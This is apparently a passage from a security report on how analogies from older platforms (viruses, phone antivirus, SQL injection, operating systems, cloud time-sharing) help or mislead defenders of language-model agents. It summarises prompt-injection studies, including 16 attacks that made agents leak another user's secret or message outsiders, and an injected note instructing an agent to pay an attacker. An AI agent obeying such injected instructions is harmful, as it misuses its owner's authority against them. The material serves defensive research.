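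Gentner's theory describes how people interpret an analogy. Gentner treats whether they should believe the result as "a separate matter", and that question concerns a defender most. A parameterised query protects a database only because the database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the input values, so another system gets the same protection only if it does this too. GPT-3's two input fields looked like a parameterised query but lacked this relation between command and input, so the likeness was what Gentner calls a "mere appearance match", which shares attributes but not relations.

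Gentner conjectured from informal observation that people easily notice near-identical cases but learn little about causes from them, because so many features match that it is hard to tell which ones are crucial. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) summarises later experiments which found that people tend to recall earlier cases by their surface features, though other researchers have disputed this. If this is true, a developer building a lending contract will more readily think of bugs in other programs than of how futures exchanges set their closing prices.

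### Viruses, oceans and forced entry

*Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) examines the comparisons that governments and their advisers use. The most familiar compares self-copying programs to biological viruses. Such a program needs a computer to run it, much as a virus needs a host cell to become active. Both spread from host to host, so terms such as quarantine and infection rate are useful for describing an outbreak.

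The student who first compared computer and biological viruses in detail, in 1980, also pointed out a limit of the analogy. A biological virus can force its way into a cell, but a program depends on the operating system to start it. Defenders can therefore stop a computer virus by controlling which programs may run, an option doctors don't have. Betz and Stevens add that the language of disease can hide who writes viruses and why.

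Their other main example is cyberspace as a shared territory, like the oceans. The comparison conveys how much trade and communication depend on cyberspace. But people, companies or states own every part of the physical network, and engineers can change what its software allows, whereas nobody can change the physics of the sea.

Military language can also mislead defenders by suggesting that they can strengthen a system as an army strengthens a wall, without knowing where the enemy will strike. Betz and Stevens quote the analyst Martin Libicki's remark that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace", because a harmful message can enter a system only by a path that lets it through. Software defenders therefore have to find that path and close it.

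Names can mislead as well. Betz and Stevens explain that the main purpose of China's "Great Firewall" is to keep out ideas that might weaken support for the government, yet some commentators have argued that it makes China's networks safer from attack. Betz and Stevens's article concerns national policy and doesn't measure whether any of these comparisons led to worse decisions. Antivirus software is a more concrete case, because researchers tested what happened when it moved to another platform.

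### Antivirus apps on phones

Desktop antivirus software could open other programs' files, monitor those programs and delete them. When antivirus companies moved to phones, their software lost this authority because Android treated a security app like any other app.

Android had good reason not to let any third-party app inspect all the others, because malware could have posed as an antivirus app and asked for that power. But the restriction also limited what legitimate scanners could find. Some malicious apps fetched their harmful code only after installation and stored it where scanners couldn't reach it. AnserverBot, discovered in September 2011, also carried a list of three security apps. If it found one on the phone, it tried to stop that app and displayed a message saying that the app had closed unexpectedly.

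The detection rates that Acar and colleagues cite, 54.7 to 79.6 percent, match results from November 2011, when researchers installed 1,260 malware samples on phones protected by four antivirus apps. The full results were wider:

| Antivirus app | Samples detected |
|---|---|
| Lookout | 79.6 percent |
| TrendMicro | 76.7 percent |
| AVG | 54.7 percent |
| Norton | 20.2 percent |

All four apps worked under the same restrictions, so the restrictions can't explain why one found four times as many samples as another. All four also missed every sample from six malware families. Some of these were very new, and the companies had probably not yet added them to their lists of known malware. A desktop scanner with an outdated list would have missed them too. The test therefore shows that these apps were unreliable in 2011, but not how much Android's restrictions contributed.

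The stronger argument against the analogy is that a malware scanner needed more authority than the programs it inspected. On Android, only the phone makers and Google, which controlled the store and the system, had that authority. Malware scanning was still useful on phones, but a company that only sold an app was badly placed to do it.

### Injectable database, confused deputy or fraud victim

Defenders of language model agents have several precedents to choose from, and each leads to a different defence.

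A defender who thinks of an agent as a database open to injection will try to separate instructions from data. As the NCSC's David C argued, this separation fails inside the model, but CaMeL shows that it can work in the surrounding software.

The confused deputy analogy implies that an agent's authority should be tied to the person making each request. Hardy's capabilities did this for the Tymshare compiler. The customer's token identified the output file, so the compiler had little left to decide. An agent has much more to decide. If a user asks it to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email and gives it permission for one payment, a false account number in the email can still misdirect the money, even though the agent is using the right person's authority for the right task. Limiting the permission to a named payee would prevent this, but someone would have to identify the payee before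 the agent reads the bill.

The third analogy compares the agent to an employee whom a fraudster might deceive. It fits because injected text often works simply by giving the agent a plausible reason to do something. Companies train staff to spot fraud, but they also assume that someone will eventually be fooled, so they limit how much one person can pay out, require a second signature, and have staff check a supplier's new bank details by calling a number already on file. These controls transfer well to agents because they still work when the employee has been deceived.

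Training is harder to rely on with a language model than with an employee. An attacker can often practise on the same model that the target uses, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on others, whereas a fraudster can't rehearse on an exact copy of a particular accountant. Using a second copy of the model as a second signatory adds little protection, since the same text may fool both. Bybit's signers had a similar weakness because they all relied on one web page.

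### The agent as an operating system

Pirch and colleagues developed a fourth analogy in much more detail in 2026. They compare the language model to the user of an operating system, whom the system shouldn't trust because an attacker may have tricked them. The agent's runtime, the ordinary software that assembles the context and runs the tools, corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel, and skills correspond to programs. The context corresponds to memory, files to storage, the gateway that receives messages to the network connection, and the timer that starts regular jobs to the scheduler.

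This analogy implies that the runtime should enforce its limits whatever the model does. Pirch and colleagues looked for nine operating-system protections in four agents: OpenClaw, the original; IronClaw, a version built for security; Nanobot, which keeps its code small; and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

| Protection | What it does in an operating system | What the study found in the agents |
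|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface | Makes programs use fixed system calls to reach files and devices | Skills can choose their own tools or replace trusted ones; NemoClaw restricts file paths but doesn't prevent replacement |
| Process isolation | Keeps each program's memory separate | None of the four attempts it |
| Sandboxing | Limits what a program can see and change | NemoClaw confines the whole agent; IronClaw confines some tools |
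| Application privileges | Gives each program only the access it needs | Limited; IronClaw has four broad permissions |
| Network filtering | Restricts which addresses a program can contact | NemoClaw filters the agent's traffic; IronClaw restricts its tools to listed addresses |
| Language-based hardening | Uses programming languages that prevent memory errors | IronClaw's core is in Rust, one such language |
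| Small trusted core | Reduces the code that has to be correct for security to hold | Nanobot's main loop has under 6,000 lines |
| System logging | Keeps a record that attackers can't easily alter | Most use a simple file that a malicious skill can overwrite |
| Data execution prevention | Stops the processor from running data as code | No reliable equivalent for text in a model's context |

The most important protection missing from the four agents is process isolation. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up next week's weather and put it in a spreadsheet. An operating system would let a weather program pass its result to a spreadsheet program without giving either access to the other's memory. In all four agents, the weather tool's output enters the same context the model uses to operate the spreadsheet, so an instruction hidden in a forecast can affect what the model does next. Pirch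 and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs.

They then tried 16 attacks, some through a malicious skill and some through messages from a person allowed to talk to the agent. They restored the machine to a clean state before each attack and monitored its system events so that they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

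All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw. Only seven succeeded against IronClaw, which the researchers attribute to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. But only seven succeeded against Nanobot too, even though 15 of the attacks applied to it, compared with 12 for IronClaw. These counts don't reflect how serious each attack was, but they give little support for ranking IronClaw's security-focused design above Nanobot's small one.

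Two attacks worked on every agent. In one, a user got the agent to reveal a secret that another user had given it. In the other, the agent messaged an outsider, although it was designed to reply only to people who contacted it. Conventional software could address both by storing each user's data separately and limiting messages to a list of permitted recipients.

Most of these tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 worked. They hadn't adapted their prompts to that model, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. IronClaw's results hardly changed, with six successful attacks instead of seven. The choice of model made a large difference for OpenClaw, though Pirch and colleagues stress that even the strongest model didn't stop every attack.

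They also conclude that some abilities of agents are "insecure by design", but don't list them. The closest they come to an example is the mixing of data and instructions in one context.

Comparing an agent's runtime to an operating system also fails to distinguish the agent from the person it works for. An operating system stops Bob from reading Alice's files, but lets Alice delete her own files or email them to a stranger. If a model acts with Alice's permissions, a runtime that enforces them perfectly will let the model do the same. To prevent that, the runtime needs information about what Alice wanted on this occasion, which operating systems have never needed.

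### The case for the old principles

In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond operating systems. They trace many software vulnerabilities to computers keeping programs and data in the same memory, and see the same mixing of programs and data in web injection attacks and in agents. They expect Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to help secure agents because those principles helped with the earlier platforms.

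Their proposed design, AgentSandbox, applies least privilege and complete mediation. It also applies defence in depth, which means using several layers so that one failure isn't fatal, and psychological acceptability, which means making security easy enough that people don't switch it off. For a user who wants to book a trip to Paris, it would work like this:

1. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services.
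2. A data minimiser selects the parts of the profile that the booking requires.
3. A temporary agent receives only those details, deals with the airlines and hotels, and disappears when the task is over.
4. A firewall converts incoming material to a fixed format and checks everything that goes out.
5. A filter checks the temporary agent's answer before the persistent agent uses it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a compromised flight-search tool that adds a note telling the agent to pay 500 dollars to the attacker. If the firewall's format for flights has no field for notes, the instruction never reaches the temporary agent. An injection that gets through must also pass the filter to remain in the persistent agent's memory. Both protections would still help if the model were easy to fool, which is a strong argument for old principles.

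Least privilege requires someone to know what the job needs. Tymshare could have listed the few files its compiler had to write. It is much harder to list in advance every site, document and payment that an agent will need to arrange a holiday. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that plans change as an agent learns new facts, so fixed rules written by hand soon become inadequate. Requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, and what counts as sensitive differs between medicine and finance. An agent's memory can also bring private details from an old task into a new one.

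Their answer is software that learns the rules, using a reward for balancing privacy against finishing the task. It stores what it learns as prompts for the data minimiser, the temporary agent and the filter. This saves the user from writing rules, but part of the protection again depends on language models following instructions correctly. The firewall's fixed rules don't have this weakness. They can reject a payment instruction in a field meant for a flight number, but they can't verify that a hotel's description of itself is honest.

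Zhang and colleagues claim that designers should use the principles, but don't claim that the principles are sufficient. This narrower claim is well supported. Pirch and colleagues found serious gaps that familiar techniques could close. The principles may be nearly enough for an agent with a narrow job, such as looking up an order's status, because a developer can specify in advance what the agent may do. They help less with a general assistant, where the hard part is deciding which actions to allow.

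### When cloud computing looked new

Defenders can also make the opposite mistake of treating an old problem as new. This happened with cloud computing, in which companies rent computers in someone else's data centre and often share a machine with strangers. *What's New About Cloud Computing Security?* (Chen, Paxson and Katz, 2010) argued that few of its security problems were fundamentally new. Many looked new only compared with the previous few years, when organisations had mostly run their own machines.

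The time-sharing systems of the 1960s and 1970s were a better precedent for cloud computing. *Cloud Security* recounts that John McCarthy suggested in 1961 that computing might one day be a public utility like the telephone system, with subscribers paying only for what they used. Project MAC, which began in July 1963, developed Multics, a large-scale shared computing system that influenced Unix and Linux. Saltzer and Schroeder had such shared computers in mind. Tymshare was in much the same business as a modern cloud provider.

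Anyone who overlooked this history risked reinventing protections. But Chen, Paxson and Katz identified two aspects of the cloud that were new to some degree: many parties with different interests had to trust one another, and customers and providers therefore needed ways to check on each other.

Sharing a machine with strangers was an old problem, but the cloud gave attackers a new way to choose whose machine they shared. Communications of the ACM reported that researchers could rent a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, and place it on the same physical computer as a target's 40 percent of the time. From there, an attacker could try to learn what the target was doing from traces in shared hardware, such as the processor's cache.

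An article on InfoQ suggested measuring the "delta", meaning how cloud computing changes security problems that people already understand. It found that the cloud made some known vulnerabilities more significant and added others. This distinction is close to the one between "worsened" and "new" in this report's verdicts, and it avoids classifying a whole platform as old or new.

The same approach works for individual precedents. Each one below helped defenders with part of a problem and could mislead them about the rest.

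| Precedent and new case | What it got right | The difference that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop antivirus, for phones | Scanning can catch known malware | An ordinary phone app lacks the authority to inspect other apps fully |
| Time-sharing, for the cloud | Strangers on one machine need strong separation | Customers and providers have to check on each other |
| Concurrent programs, for reentrancy | Other code can run between two steps | The attacker chooses the timing, within one transaction |
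| Dishonest brokers, for front-running | Trading ahead of a large order is profitable | The orders are public, so there is no insider to exclude |
| SQL injection, for agents | Data should not be able to change commands | The model has no fixed rule that separates them |
| Confused deputy, for agents | Authority should match the person making the request | The agent can misuse the right person's authority |
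| Operating system user, for agents | Limits should hold even if the model is fooled | A permitted action may not be what the owner wanted |
| Fraud victim, for agents | Someone will eventually be deceived, so limit the damage | Attackers can rehearse on copies of the same model |
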